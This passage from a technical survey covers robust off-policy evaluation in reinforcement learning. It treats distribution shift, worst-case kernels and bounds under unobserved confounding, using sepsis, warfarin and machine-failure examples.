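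Revenue from one buyer drops to zero once the price exceeds what they are willing to pay. Xu and colleagues assume that willingness to pay varies smoothly across buyers, so average revenue is a smooth function of price. Evaluation then requires fitting three models, one for past prices and two for outcomes. The learned policy's shortfall from the best worst-case value shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) or n^(−2/5), depending on the degree of smoothness, compared with n^(−1/4) in earlier work. They also assume the radius is small enough that the adversary cannot prevent all sales, which rules out the problem seen with the voters.

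Their test on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia is inconclusive. The new method scored 6.350 in a simulated worst case, compared with 6.254 for simple weighting and 6.201 for a policy that ignored shifts, but the standard errors ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. The policies learned from hotels with one to three stars, and the stress-test records came from the same dataset, so these scores do not show how the policies would perform on more expensive hotels.

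### Letting only named covariates shift

A ball around the whole distribution allows any kind of change. In the clinic example, the worst-case value depends heavily on what the adversary may alter within a divergence of 0.1:

| What may change | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 |
| The mix of younger and older patients | 0.612 |
| The success rate within each age group | 0.512 |
| Both, within one joint ball | 0.485 |

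In *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (2022), Singh, Joshi and colleagues ask an expert which covariates Z may shift, and they assume that the distribution of everything else given Z stays the same. Their method, ROPE, allows the new density of Z to be at most 1/α times the old one. If g(z) is the target policy's average reward for people with Z = z, the worst-case value is the CVaR of g(Z), which is its mean over the fraction α of people for whom it is lowest.

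For the clinic with α = 0.5, the worst-case success rate is 0.5, the rate for older patients, and a smaller α cannot lower it. Applying the same limit to the joint distribution gives 0.4 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 0.3, because the adversary can select individual failures as well as groups of patients. If Z is continuous, few people share the same value, so Singh and colleagues also have to assume that average rewards change smoothly with Z.

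They support the idea with loan data, in which only 4 of 28 features changed between the periods before and after 2006. Their first healthcare test used records of 5,528 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. The reward was 1 for choosing the correct dose. They removed some patients whose race was recorded. This increased the share of patients of unknown race, for whom the policy worked less well. ROPE estimated the policy's value in this changed population more accurately than ordinary evaluation, which had a mean squared error of about 0.1, and the joint ball, which had one of about 0.7.

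The mean squared error of 0.7 for the joint ball is surprisingly high. It corresponds to a typical error above 0.8, but with α = 0.8 the adversary can lower a success rate by at most 0.2. Most of the error must come from something other than taking the worst case over the ball, perhaps the estimator.

The other healthcare test used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with rewards of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The nominal value of a treatment policy was −0.037. Its worst-case value was −0.939 when all parts of the patient's state could shift, and −0.662 under ROPE, when only glucose levels could. ROPE's value could not be lower than the joint one because its uncertainty set is a subset of the joint set. The experiment does not compare either figure with the policy's true value after a shift, so it does not show which is more accurate.

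In a synthetic test, ordinary evaluation was most accurate for small shifts, ROPE for moderate ones and the joint ball for large ones. The joint ball did well under large shifts, even though only a named covariate shifted, because it was more pessimistic at the same α. A smaller α might have helped ROPE in the same way.

Naming the covariates that may change makes sense when there is evidence that everything else will stay the same. A hospital may know that its new patients will be older, but if the nursing is also different, their outcomes may change in ways that ROPE's bound would not cover. Wibowo and colleagues advise limiting any claim of robustness to the kinds of change that someone has tested.

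By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) holds the distribution of covariates fixed and lets only the distribution of outcomes given the covariates change. It again uses a doubly robust estimator that is asymptotically normal. A worst-case analysis may not be necessary if some data from the new population already exist. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), for example, combines records from several populations to evaluate a policy in a population with very little data.

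### From one decision to many

A ball around the whole distribution does not extend neatly to an MDP. One option is to put a single ball around entire histories of states and actions. For a fixed policy, the divergence between the histories under a kernel U and those under the nominal kernel P is

$$\mathbb E_U\Big[\sum_t D\big(U(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

A limit on this sum, like the shared budgets discussed earlier, is generally not rectangular, so ordinary robust dynamic programming does not give the exact answer.

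The other option is a separate ball at every state and action. This is rectangular, but the adversary gets a new allowance at each step, and the deviations accumulate. For the machine from the earlier sections, a limit of 0.0444 per step lets the adversary double the risk of failure to 0.2, which lowers the value from 5.263 to 3.571. Under this adversary the machine works for five steps on average, so the total divergence is 5 × 0.0444 = 0.222. A single limit of 0.0444 on the whole history gives a worst-case value of about 4.45.

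The worst distribution in that single ball raises the risk of failure to about 15% on the first step, and the risk then falls back towards 10% on later steps, when rewards count for less. No fixed kernel produces this pattern. An analyst could still estimate the 4.45 by treating each history as one decision and using the estimator of Blanchet and colleagues. But with several actions available at each step, the importance weights would again be products that grow with the length of the history.

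In their version for MDPs, including the sepsis test, Singh and colleagues use a separate uncertainty set for each state. Limiting the shift to glucose makes each set smaller, but the adversary can still choose different glucose dynamics in every state, even if a new hospital's patients would differ in the same way in all of them. Their sepsis scenario also changes the share of patients with diabetes. This alters the distribution of starting states, which neither of the two uncertainty sets covers.

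## Sepsis treatment when the records omit a cause of past decisions

Records of sepsis treatment can mislead an analyst even if the hospital and its patients never change. Patients often reach the emergency department without a medical record, and doctors must decide within hours on antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay both the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics, and also makes the illness more dangerous. If the records omit the heart failure, late antibiotics look more harmful than they are.

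Without some limit on such confounders, the records are compatible with almost any value for a new policy. Namkoong and colleagues therefore limit how far an unrecorded variable c can change the odds of a past action. For any two actions a and a′, any two values c and c′, and the same recorded history h, they assume

$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,c)}{\pi_b(a'\mid h,c)}\cdot\frac{\pi_b(a'\mid h,c')}{\pi_b(a\mid h,c')}\le\Gamma.$$

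Γ = 1 means there is no confounding. With Γ = 2, the odds of choosing one treatment over another can differ by at most a factor of two between any two values of c.

### Ten slightly confounded decisions

Even Γ = 2 can ruin an evaluation if one confounder affects many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this in an example with no states. The outcome equals the confounder c, which is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the others. The doctors' decisions don't affect the outcome, so every policy is worth 1/2. At each decision, the doctors act with probability 0.586 if c is 1 and 0.414 if c is 0. The odds of acting are therefore √2 and 1/√2, which differ by a factor of Γ = 2.

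The doctors are √2 times as likely to act once for a patient with c = 1, so they are 32 times as likely to act ten times in a row. Therefore, 32 in 33 of the patients for whom they acted all ten times have the outcome 1. Importance sampling, with behaviour probabilities estimated from the recorded history, estimates the value of "always act" as 32/33, or 0.97, and that of "never act" as 0.03. The estimate for "always act" would be 0.59 with one decision, 0.85 with five and 0.999 with twenty.

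A worst-case bound that allows for this much distortion is too wide to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the confounder affects only one decision, at a known step. This assumption suits settings in which an expert makes one decision partly on unrecorded impressions and the staff otherwise follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. In their sepsis example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival.

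### Bounding outcomes that nobody observed

Suppose half of the patients received a drug and 80% of them survived. To evaluate a policy of giving everyone the drug, an analyst needs to know how many of the untreated patients would have survived with it. They may differ from the treated patients in ways that the records omit, but Γ limits the difference. With Γ = 2, their odds of survival on the drug are at least half the treated patients' odds of 4:1, which is 2:1. At least two thirds of them would therefore have survived, so the policy's survival rate is at least 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.733.

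For other kinds of reward, the lowest possible average among patients who received a different action is the number κ that solves

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-\kappa)_+\big]=\Gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(\kappa-Y)_+\big],$$

where Y is the total reward of patients who did receive the action, with importance weights for the later decisions. The same κ minimises a squared loss that counts outcomes below κ Γ times as heavily as outcomes above it. An analyst can therefore fit κ as a function of the patient's history with ordinary regression methods, including neural networks. A direct extension of earlier work on single decisions would need one regression for every sequence of actions, or 32,768 for five steps with eight actions each. Namkoong and colleagues average over the target policy's later actions and need only eight.

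They compare this bound with a naive one, which divides every positive reward by Γ and multiplies every negative reward by Γ. In the drug example, the naive bound is only 0.4 because it ignores that probabilities have to add up to 1.

### Simulated sepsis and autism treatment

The sepsis simulator has 1,440 states and runs for at most five steps, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. Two of the policies differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the first step, and the one that gives them is better. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients with a better outlook, which the records omit, so standard OPE overestimated the benefit of antibiotics.

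Namkoong and colleagues then generated records with a true Γ of 5 and raised the Γ in their bounds until they could no longer rank the two policies. The antibiotic policy remained ahead up to Γ = 5.6 with the regression-based bound, but they lost the ranking at 1.75 with the naive bound. An analyst who correctly believed that Γ was no more than 5 could therefore have recommended antibiotics only with the regression-based bound.

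The other test used a simulator based on a randomised trial with minimally verbal autistic children. An adaptive policy starts with therapist-led language sessions and adds a speech-generating device at week 12 for children who respond slowly. The alternative uses the device throughout. Unrecorded impressions influence who gets the device at week 12, with a true Γ of 2. When the adaptive policy was actually worse, standard OPE ranked it first, but the bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. When the adaptive policy was better, the bound confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. In a run without confounding, the regression-based bound confirmed the advantage up to Γ = 2.78 and the naive bound up to 1.32.

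Both simulators are built so that the one-decision assumption holds. In a real hospital, undiagnosed heart failure would still be there on the second day and could influence later treatment. The method also relies on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that beyond about ten steps, too few records resemble the treatment the target policy would choose.

### A fresh confounder at every step

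Another way to avoid the exponential error is to assume that a confounder affects every decision but takes a new, independent value each time. Kallus and Zhou call this memoryless confounding. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a central bank that reacts to oil shocks. An earthquake in an oil field this quarter does not make another more likely next quarter.

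The machine whose operators listen to it before deciding also fits this description, if each day's noise is independent of the day before. In the first section, they ran it on every quiet day, which no finite Γ allows. Suppose instead that they run it on two-thirds of quiet days and a third of noisy days. Half of all days are noisy, but only a third of the days they run it are. If the risk of failure is 5% on quiet days and 20% on noisy ones, the recorded failure rate is 10%. Running the machine every day would give a failure rate of 12.5%, so the value of that policy is 4.706, whereas the recorded rate would give 5.263.

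The same thing happens in any state. The records show what followed action a among the cases in which someone chose a, while the target policy will take a in all cases. By Bayes' rule, the kernel U that the target policy will meet is related to the recorded kernel P by

$$U(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s,c)}\,\middle|\,s,a,s'\right].$$

The analyst can estimate π_b(a | s) from the records but not π_b(a | s, c). In this part of the literature, Γ limits the factor by which c can raise or lower the odds of an action from their average in that state. Namkoong and colleagues define Γ by comparing the odds under two values of c, and Bruns-Smith notes that their Γ is roughly the square of this one. The operators' odds of running the machine are 2 on quiet days, 1/2 on noisy days and 1 on average, so Γ is 2 here but would be 4 under the other definition.

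The limit on the odds becomes a limit on the kernel:

$$\alpha\le\frac{U(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\le\beta,\qquad \alpha=\pi_b+\frac{1-\pi_b}{\Gamma},\qquad \beta=\pi_b+\Gamma\,(1-\pi_b),$$

where π_b is short for π_b(a | s). If the behaviour policy always took the action, both limits are 1 and there is nothing to be uncertain about. For an action that it rarely took, they are close to 1/Γ and Γ.

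For the machine, α is 0.75 and β is 1.5. The adversary can raise the risk of failure from 10% to 15%, which gives a worst-case value of 4.255. This bound is sharp because 4.255 would be the true value if the machine failed only on noisy days, with a risk of 30%, and that case would produce the same records.

These limits apply separately to each state and action, and a confounder drawn anew at each step does not link one step to the next. The uncertainty set is therefore sa-rectangular, and robust dynamic programming applies. The adversary represents ignorance about why clinicians acted as they did, rather than a future change in the environment. The set contains the true kernel if Γ is large enough.

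### Confounders that last

The memoryless assumption rules out permanent differences. If some machines were always noisy and others always quiet, a machine that had run for a long time would probably be quiet. Its risk would then depend on its age as well as on whether it was working, so the recorded states would no longer form an MDP. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) point out in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* that this part of the assumption is testable, because memoryless confounding leaves the recorded states and actions Markovian. Passing such a test would not prove the assumption.

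Bruns-Smith warns that unobserved variables in medicine, such as socio-economic status and undocumented chronic illness, are almost always persistent. Kallus and Zhou, however, list socio-economic status among the confounders that their assumption allows. They require that switching to the target policy changes the frequency of each recorded state by the same factor for every value of the confounder. A trait that affects how patients respond to treatment will usually violate this, so it is safer to follow Bruns-Smith and treat persistent traits as outside the assumption.

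### Bounds for problems with few states

Kallus and Zhou bound the long-run average reward when there are finitely many states. Their main unknown is each state's density ratio, which must satisfy a balance condition that also contains the unknown action probabilities. For any proposed density ratios, a linear program can check whether some confounder within the limit Γ fits the data. They prove that the bounds are sharp and that every value between them is the average reward under some model that fits the data within this limit.

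Finding the two ends of this range is much harder, because the density ratios are multiplied by the unknown probabilities, which makes the problem nonconvex. The size of an exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Kallus and Zhou suggest a general-purpose solver for small problems and a form of gradient descent for larger ones. As with the search for a worst kernel, stopping the optimization too early makes the reported range too narrow.

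Bruns-Smith uses a model of the environment to get tighter bounds. In addition to Γ, the analyst chooses a limit Δ on how far the confounder can change the odds of each next state. This helps because a confounder that doesn't affect the transitions causes no bias, however strongly it affects the actions. A doctor or engineer may know enough about the mechanism to choose a reasonable Δ. The method also requires the action probabilities to sum to 1 for each value of the confounder. This links the actions within a state, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular.

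In four small benchmark environments, Bruns-Smith tested whether these bounds could still show that the target policy was better than the behaviour policy. The bounds that used Γ alone and treated each action separately stopped showing this at Γ = 6 in one environment and before Γ = 3 in the other three. The model-based bounds still showed it in two environments for every Γ and Δ up to 10, and in a third for every Γ up to 10 when Δ was 2.

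With confounding in only the first step, Bruns-Smith also compared the model-based bound with that of Namkoong and colleagues:

| Environment | Value without confounding | Model-based bound | Bound of Namkoong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.519 | 0.254 | 0.044 |
| Graph | 0.701 | 0.399 | 0.028 |
| Mountain car | −15.69 | −15.96 | −64.50 |
| Grid | −0.359 | −0.411 | −2.391 |

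Bruns-Smith attributes the gap mainly to the memoryless assumption, which Namkoong and colleagues do not make. The tighter bound is therefore the better choice only if that assumption is true. If the confounder persists, the bound may be wrong.

### Robust fitted Q-evaluation

Patients' vital signs take too many values for a table of states. Bruns-Smith and Zhou handle this case by adapting fitted Q-evaluation. For a chosen Γ, their method works as follows:

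1. Estimate the recorded frequency π_b(a | s) of each action and compute α for every transition.
2. Using the current estimate v̂ of the worst-case value, compute Y = r + γv̂(s′) for every transition.
3. Use quantile regression to estimate, for each state and action, the level Z that Y falls below with probability 1/(1 + Γ).
4. Replace each Y with the pseudo-outcome

$$\tilde Y=\alpha Y+(1-\alpha)\Big[Z-(1+\Gamma)(Z-Y)_+\Big].$$

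5. Fit a new Q-function that predicts Ỹ from the state and action, average it over the target policy's actions to get a new v̂, and return to step 2.

The average of the expression in square brackets is the CVaR formula from the section on computing the worst case, with Z in place of η and α in place of 1/Λ. The adversary again makes the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes more likely.

Suppose the current estimate for a working machine is 4. Y is then 4.6 if the machine survives the step and 1 if it fails. Failures make up 10% of the outcomes, so the cutoff for the worst third is Z = 4.6. The pseudo-outcome is 4.6 for a survival and −0.8 for a failure. Their average is 0.9 × 4.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 4.06, the same value that robust dynamic programming gives when it starts from 4. Further rounds converge to 4.255.

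The pseudo-outcome is orthogonal with respect to Z. CVaR is the maximum of the bracketed average over all possible levels, so a small error in Z barely changes the average. The error can only lower it, which makes the bound slightly more conservative. If the analyst sets Z at 4.5 instead of 4.6, the result is 4.04 instead of 4.06. A simpler version, which averages only the outcomes at or below Z, gives 3.26 with Z = 4.5 and 6.36 with Z = 4.6. The machine is an extreme case because Y has only two possible values, whereas Bruns-Smith and Zhou's theory assumes continuous transitions.

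With the orthogonal version, the error in Z only has to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4. For linear models, Bruns-Smith and Zhou also prove that the coefficients of the worst-case Q-function are asymptotically normal, which gives confidence intervals for the bound. Their main error analysis leaves out the error in estimating π_b. The method estimates the whole Q-function because it is also meant for choosing policies, whereas Bennett and colleagues' estimator, covered in the next section, estimates the average value of one policy.

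### Tests with simulated data

Bruns-Smith and Zhou used a simulation with 25 state variables, two actions and four steps to test the version that also chooses the policy. They compared the estimates with the true worst-case values over 100 trials. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration, which corresponds to Γ = 1, had a mean squared error of 0.29.

| Γ | Mean squared error, simple version | Mean squared error, orthogonal version |
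|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5.25 | 10.87 | 0.56 |
| 8.5 | 50.72 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 432.9 | 2.69 |

A larger Γ makes estimation harder because the estimate depends on outcomes further out in the tail. At Γ = 15, the simple version chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time and the orthogonal version 0.004%. In a harder test with 100 state variables and less data, even ordinary fitted Q-iteration chose the wrong action 28% of the time. At Γ = 15 in that test, the simple version was wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the orthogonal version 30%.

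They also bounded how much the worst case can lower a policy's value in a simple model with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. The bound grows only with the logarithm of Γ, but it grows in proportion to the number of steps in a stable system, where disturbances die out, and exponentially with the number of steps if disturbances grow over time.

### Sepsis records from intensive care

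The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The data cover the 72 hours after the onset of sepsis and include vital signs, blood counts and other measurements. Each of the 25 actions is a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is 1 for leaving the hospital and −1 for death. Bruns-Smith and Zhou used gradient-boosted trees for all the regressions and a horizon of 11 steps.

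Without confounding, the policy recommended by fitted Q-iteration had a clearly positive value for most patients, and a positive value even at the tenth percentile. With Γ = 2, its average worst-case value was slightly negative, so with a fairly modest confounder the policy could do more harm than good. A policy chosen for its worst-case value at Γ = 2 still had a positive average, but with a long negative tail. At Γ = 3, even the best achievable worst-case values were mostly negative.

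Planning for the worst case also changed the recommended treatment. As Γ rose from 1 to 2.5, the policy left many more patients untreated and gave fluids alone to far fewer. The number receiving both fluids and vasopressors rose more than tenfold. Bruns-Smith and Zhou present the study as an illustration of why caution is necessary, and its results are not recommendations for doctors.

The exact figures are doubtful. About 1,600 starting states had a worst-case value of −1 or less under the ordinary policy, and nearly 1,000 under the robust one. A patient can die only once, so no true value can be below −1. With Γ = 2, the adversary can at most halve the probability of any recorded outcome, so it cannot make death certain for a patient who had some chance of survival. At least some of these extreme values must therefore come from errors in the fitted models. The memoryless assumption is also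 doubtful for sepsis patients, because their unrecorded illnesses last from one decision to the next.

### More than two actions

With two actions, such as giving or withholding a drug, the bounds of Bruns-Smith and Zhou are sharp because the worst cases for both actions can hold at once. In those cases, the patients who seldom received the drug would have done badly on it, and the patients who usually received it would have done badly without it. Both would be true if unrecorded information had led doctors to choose well.

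With three actions, the separate worst cases may contradict each other. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give an example with Γ = 3 in which the recorded frequencies of the actions are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. In the worst case for each action on its own, its probability given the confounder must always take one of two values:

| Recorded frequency | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/16 | 3/8 |
| 1/3 | 1/7 | 3/5 |
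| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The three probabilities must add up to 1 for every value of the confounder, but no choice of one value from each row adds up to 1. The closest sum is 0.955. No single confounder can produce all three worst cases, so a bound that combines them is valid but too pessimistic.

The loss of sharpness matters only if the target policy randomises among the actions in a state. A deterministic policy uses one row of the kernel per state, and the limits for each row are exact on their own. It therefore does not explain the negative values in the sepsis study, where the evaluated policies choose the single best action. It also does not fully explain Bruns-Smith's earlier results. In the mountain-car environment, which has two actions, the model-based bound was tighter even with practically no limit on the transitions, probably because the model gave the confounder just two, equally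 common values.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, return to problems with a single decision and any number of actions. They derive an explicit formula for the worst-case value and an estimator with the lowest possible asymptotic variance. They criticise Bruns-Smith and Zhou's bounds as not sharp for more than two actions. But their own formula also adds up the worst cases of the separate actions, so the three-action example, which involves a single decision, applies to it too. Their bound is therefore valid, but not always sharp for policies that randomise among three or more actions.

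In their simulations, the new estimator did better than two other methods when confounding was strong. They measured how much each learned policy improved the outcome over choosing treatments at random. With a true Γ of 6, the improvement was 0.89 for the new method, 0.40 for an earlier robust method by Kallus and Zhou, and 0.18 for an ordinary doubly robust method. With a true Γ of 2, confounding was weaker and protecting against it reduced the improvement, which was 1.12 for the new method and 1.30 for the ordinary one.

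### Choosing Γ

Analysts usually choose Γ by comparing the missing variable with recorded ones. They can leave a recorded variable out of the model of past decisions and see how much the odds of treatment change. In Bruns-Smith and Zhou's example, smoking has an effective Γ of 1.5, and someone who believes that no missing variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might choose Γ = 3. But "twice" is ambiguous, because two independent variables that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by only 2.25.

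As with Λ, it may be easier to report the Γ at which a decision would change. Running the machine every day stops being better than an alternative worth 4 when the risk of failure reaches one in six, which requires a Γ of about 2.33 if the operators ran it on half of all days. Papers define Γ differently, which matters when comparing these figures. For example, the 5.6 in the sepsis simulation corresponds to roughly 2.4 under the definition used for MIMIC-III.

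The data cannot test any of these choices, which is a common objection. In the machine example, the recorded failure rate is 10% whether the risks on quiet and noisy days are 10% and 10%, 5% and 20%, or 0% and 30%. The true failure rate of running every day would be 10%, 12.5% or 15%, respectively. The objection applies at least as strongly to ordinary OPE, which assumes without evidence that Γ is 1.

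Choosing the Γ that gives the best results is also risky. Hess and colleagues tested their method on a stroke trial with four treatments, and created confounding by removing 60% of certain patients according to their blood pressure and then deleting the blood pressure readings. If the four groups were equally large and half of the patients had above-average blood pressure, Γ would be about 1.9, but their method performed best with Γ set to 24. The best setting for learning a policy may therefore be a poor estimate of the amount of confounding.

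Recording the machine's noise for a month would show how much it affects both the operators and the failures, which the old records cannot show. Where a new policy can be tried safely, the bounds also help decide what to try. In a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, a learning algorithm used upper bounds from confounded records to limit how much it overestimated the value of untested actions. Over 250 episodes, its total regret was less than half that of the same algorithm without the records. When the algorithm treated the confounded records as ordinary data, its regret was more than ten times as high as with no records.

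## A sharp estimator for perturbed dynamics, with confidence intervals

Robust fitted Q-evaluation takes its bound directly from an estimated Q-function, so any error in the Q-function becomes an error in the bound. Bennett and colleagues correct the bound with a density ratio, much as the doubly robust estimator does when the environment stays the same. The corrected estimate has a standard error, so an analyst can subtract a margin based on that error to get a lower limit that accounts for a changed environment and a limited number of records.

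### The records and the target

The data are n independent records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The recorded states and actions may follow any distribution, and the state may be continuous. Bennett and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the analyst knows the reward function and the distribution of starting states.

The adversary may multiply or divide the density of each next state by up to Λ(s, a). This limit can differ between states and actions, so an analyst could use 1 where the physics is well understood and 3 where it is not. The uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The method estimates the policy's worst-case value over this set, and a symmetric version estimates the best-case value. Both bounds are sharp because some kernel in the set attains each.

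The method needs three nuisance functions:

- the worst-case Q-function Q̲(s, a), whose average over the target policy's actions is the worst-case value v̲(s);
- the threshold z(s, a), which is the level that the next state's worst-case value falls below with probability 1/(1 + Λ);
- the worst-case density ratio w̲(s, a), which is the target policy's discounted share of visits to a state and action under the worst kernel, divided by their share of the data.

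A version of robust fitted Q-evaluation estimates the Q-function and the threshold. The density ratio is harder to estimate because none of the data come from the worst-case transition kernel.

### How the threshold identifies the worst kernel

The CVaR formula gives the lowest average that the adversary can reach. The threshold also shows which kernel reaches it. If exactly 1/(1 + Λ) of the next states have values at or below z, the worst kernel is

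$$\frac{\underline U(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)}=\begin{cases}\Lambda & \text{if }\underline v(s')\le z(s,a),\\[2pt] 1/\Lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The worst kernel makes the bad next states Λ times as likely and divides the probability of every other state by Λ. An analyst can therefore imitate it by reweighting ordinary records. With Λ = 2, each recorded transition to a bad state counts twice and every other transition counts as half.

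Bennett and colleagues' first experiment illustrates this. The state is a number from 0 to 5, and lower is better. Without control, the next state after 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 2. With Λ = 2, the probability of the worst third of outcomes, those from 1.6 to 2, rises from one third to two thirds, which raises the average next state from 1.4 to 1.6.

The machine from the earlier sections is harder to handle, because it has only two outcomes and every survival lies exactly on the threshold. The analyst has to split the ties by giving 7 of every 27 survivals a weight of 2 and the other 20 a weight of 0.5. The average weight of a survival is then 0.889, which lowers the probability of survival from 0.9 to 0.8. The main theory avoids such ties by assuming that values vary continuously around the threshold.

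### Estimating the density ratio

Let ξ be the weight of a transition, either Λ or 1/Λ. The worst-case density ratio satisfies the same kind of balance condition as the ordinary one, with ξ added. For any function f of the state,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\underline w(s,a)\,\big(f(s)-\gamma\,\xi f(s')\big)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[f(s_0)].$$

In the first section's example, where the data come from the target policy itself and Λ is 2, the machine is working in 52.6% of the discounted data. If f is 1 for a working machine and 0 for a failed one, the condition becomes 0.526 × w̲ × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.1, so w̲ is 0.679 when the machine is working. Swapping the two values of f gives a w̲ of 1.357 when it has failed.

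With continuous states, an analyst cannot check every f, so Bennett and colleagues use a minimax method. Given a density ratio, the algorithm searches for the function f that violates the condition most, adjusts the ratio to reduce that violation, and repeats. In the machine example, a natural first guess is a ratio of 1 everywhere, since the data come from the target policy. The left side is then 0.147 instead of 0.1, so the search quickly finds the violation. A penalty on the size of f prevents the search from inflating a violation by multiplying f by a large number. In the experiments, neural networks represented both the ratio and f, and each f that the search found added a condition that later ratios had to meet.

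The density ratio is the hardest of the three functions to estimate. If the threshold is slightly wrong, some next states end up on the wrong side of it, and with Λ = 8 their weights are wrong by a factor of 64. The error bound for the density ratio therefore grows in proportion to the error in the threshold, while the bound for the Q-function grows only with the square of that error. The minimax theory also assumes that the candidate functions f are varied enough to detect any error in the ratio.

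*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) estimates density ratios another way, without a common and demanding assumption about the models used for fitting, and then uses them to make fitted Q-evaluation more stable. The method is for an unchanged environment, but it could perhaps be extended to worst-case changes, since the worst-case kernel is a reweighting of the recorded one.

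### The effect of one more record

To combine the three functions, Bennett and colleagues derive the influence function of the worst-case value, which describes how the value changes when the data contain slightly more of one kind of transition. An extra transition from s and a to s′ makes s′ look more likely after s and a. This changes the worst-case value at s and a, and the values of all states that lead there. The density ratio measures how much these changes matter, because it reflects how often the process reaches s and a under the worst kernel. The threshold also changes, but this has no first-order effect because the correct threshold maximises the CVaR formula.

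The resulting influence function is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\underline w(s,a)\,\big[r+\gamma\,\tilde v(s')-\underline Q(s,a)\big],$$

where the adjusted value of the next state is

$$\tilde v(s')=\frac1\Lambda\,\underline v(s')+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\Big[z-(1+\Lambda)\big(z-\underline v(s')\big)_+\Big].$$

For a machine with 10,000 recorded working steps, 1,000 of which ended in failure, the worst-case value is 3.571. According to the formula, one more recorded failure lowers this value by 0.0021, and one more recorded survival raises it by 0.0002. Recalculating the value from the new failure rate gives the same changes.

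The estimator adds the average of the influence function to the value given by the fitted Q-function:

$$\hat V=\mathbb E[\hat v(s_0)]+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)n}\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(s_i,a_i)\big[r_i+\gamma\,\tilde v(s_i')-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big].$$

With Λ = 1, this is the ordinary doubly robust estimator, and the method uses cross-fitting in the same way.

Suppose an analyst overestimates the worst-case value of a working machine as 4 and sets the threshold to 4 as well. The adjusted value is 4 after a survival and −4 after a failure, for an average of 3.2. For a working machine, the term in square brackets then averages 1 + 0.9 × 3.2 − 4 = −0.12. With the correct density ratio, the correction is 10 × 0.526 × 0.679 × (−0.12) = −0.429, which lowers the estimate from 4 to the correct value, 3.571. If the density ratio is 10% too high, the estimate is 3.529, only 1.2% too low.

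### How accurate the three functions must be

The estimator's total error is at most of the order of

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+e_w\,e_Q+\big(e_Q^{\max}\big)^2+\big(e_z^{\max}\big)^2,$$

where e_w and e_Q are average errors in the density ratio and the Q-function, and the last two terms contain the largest errors of the Q-function and the threshold in any state. (The theorem measures the error in the density ratio indirectly, by how badly the ratio violates the balance condition.)

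The squared terms arise because the evaluation is robust. In ordinary evaluation, a perfect density ratio corrects for any error in the Q-function. In robust evaluation, an error in the Q-function can also put next states on the wrong side of the threshold, and the density ratio cannot fully correct that. If the analyst knew which next states were bad, either a correct ratio or a correct Q-function would again be enough.

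For the 1/√n term to dominate, the product of the errors in the density ratio and the Q-function must shrink faster than 1/√n, and the largest errors in the Q-function and the threshold must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The estimator is then asymptotically normal, with the lowest variance that any regular estimator can achieve. A bound taken directly from a flexible Q-function may have an error that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Reducing that error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many records, compared with 100 times as many for the corrected estimator.

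The condition on the largest error is hard to guarantee, because machine-learning theory usually controls average errors, and an estimate that is accurate on average can still be far off in a rare state. Bennett and colleagues bound the largest error using the average error by assuming that the functions are smooth, but this works poorly when the state has many variables. Their sepsis simulator has 46. At the usual rates for estimating a general smooth function of 46 continuous variables, the function would need more than 23 derivatives to meet the condition. The appendix gives an alternative condition on root-mean-square errors, which must shrink faster than n to the power −3/8, but for general functions this requires even more smoothness. Neural networks can do better if the true functions have a simpler structure, but an analyst can rarely confirm that they do.

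### A lower limit for both kinds of doubt

A 95% lower limit is the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors:

$$\hat V-1.64\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here σ̂ is the sample standard deviation of the individual correction terms. The multiplier is 1.64 instead of 1.96 because only an overestimate matters. If the kernel at deployment belongs to the uncertainty set, the policy's real value is at least the worst-case value, so in large samples the chance that the real value lies below this limit is at most about 5%.

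For the machine with Λ = 2, σ is about 6.89. With 10,000 recorded working steps, a typical lower limit is 3.46, slightly below the worst-case value of 3.571. With 100 steps, it is 2.44. A 95% interval for the whole range from worst case to best case runs from 1.96 standard errors below the worst-case estimate to 1.96 standard errors above the best-case estimate.

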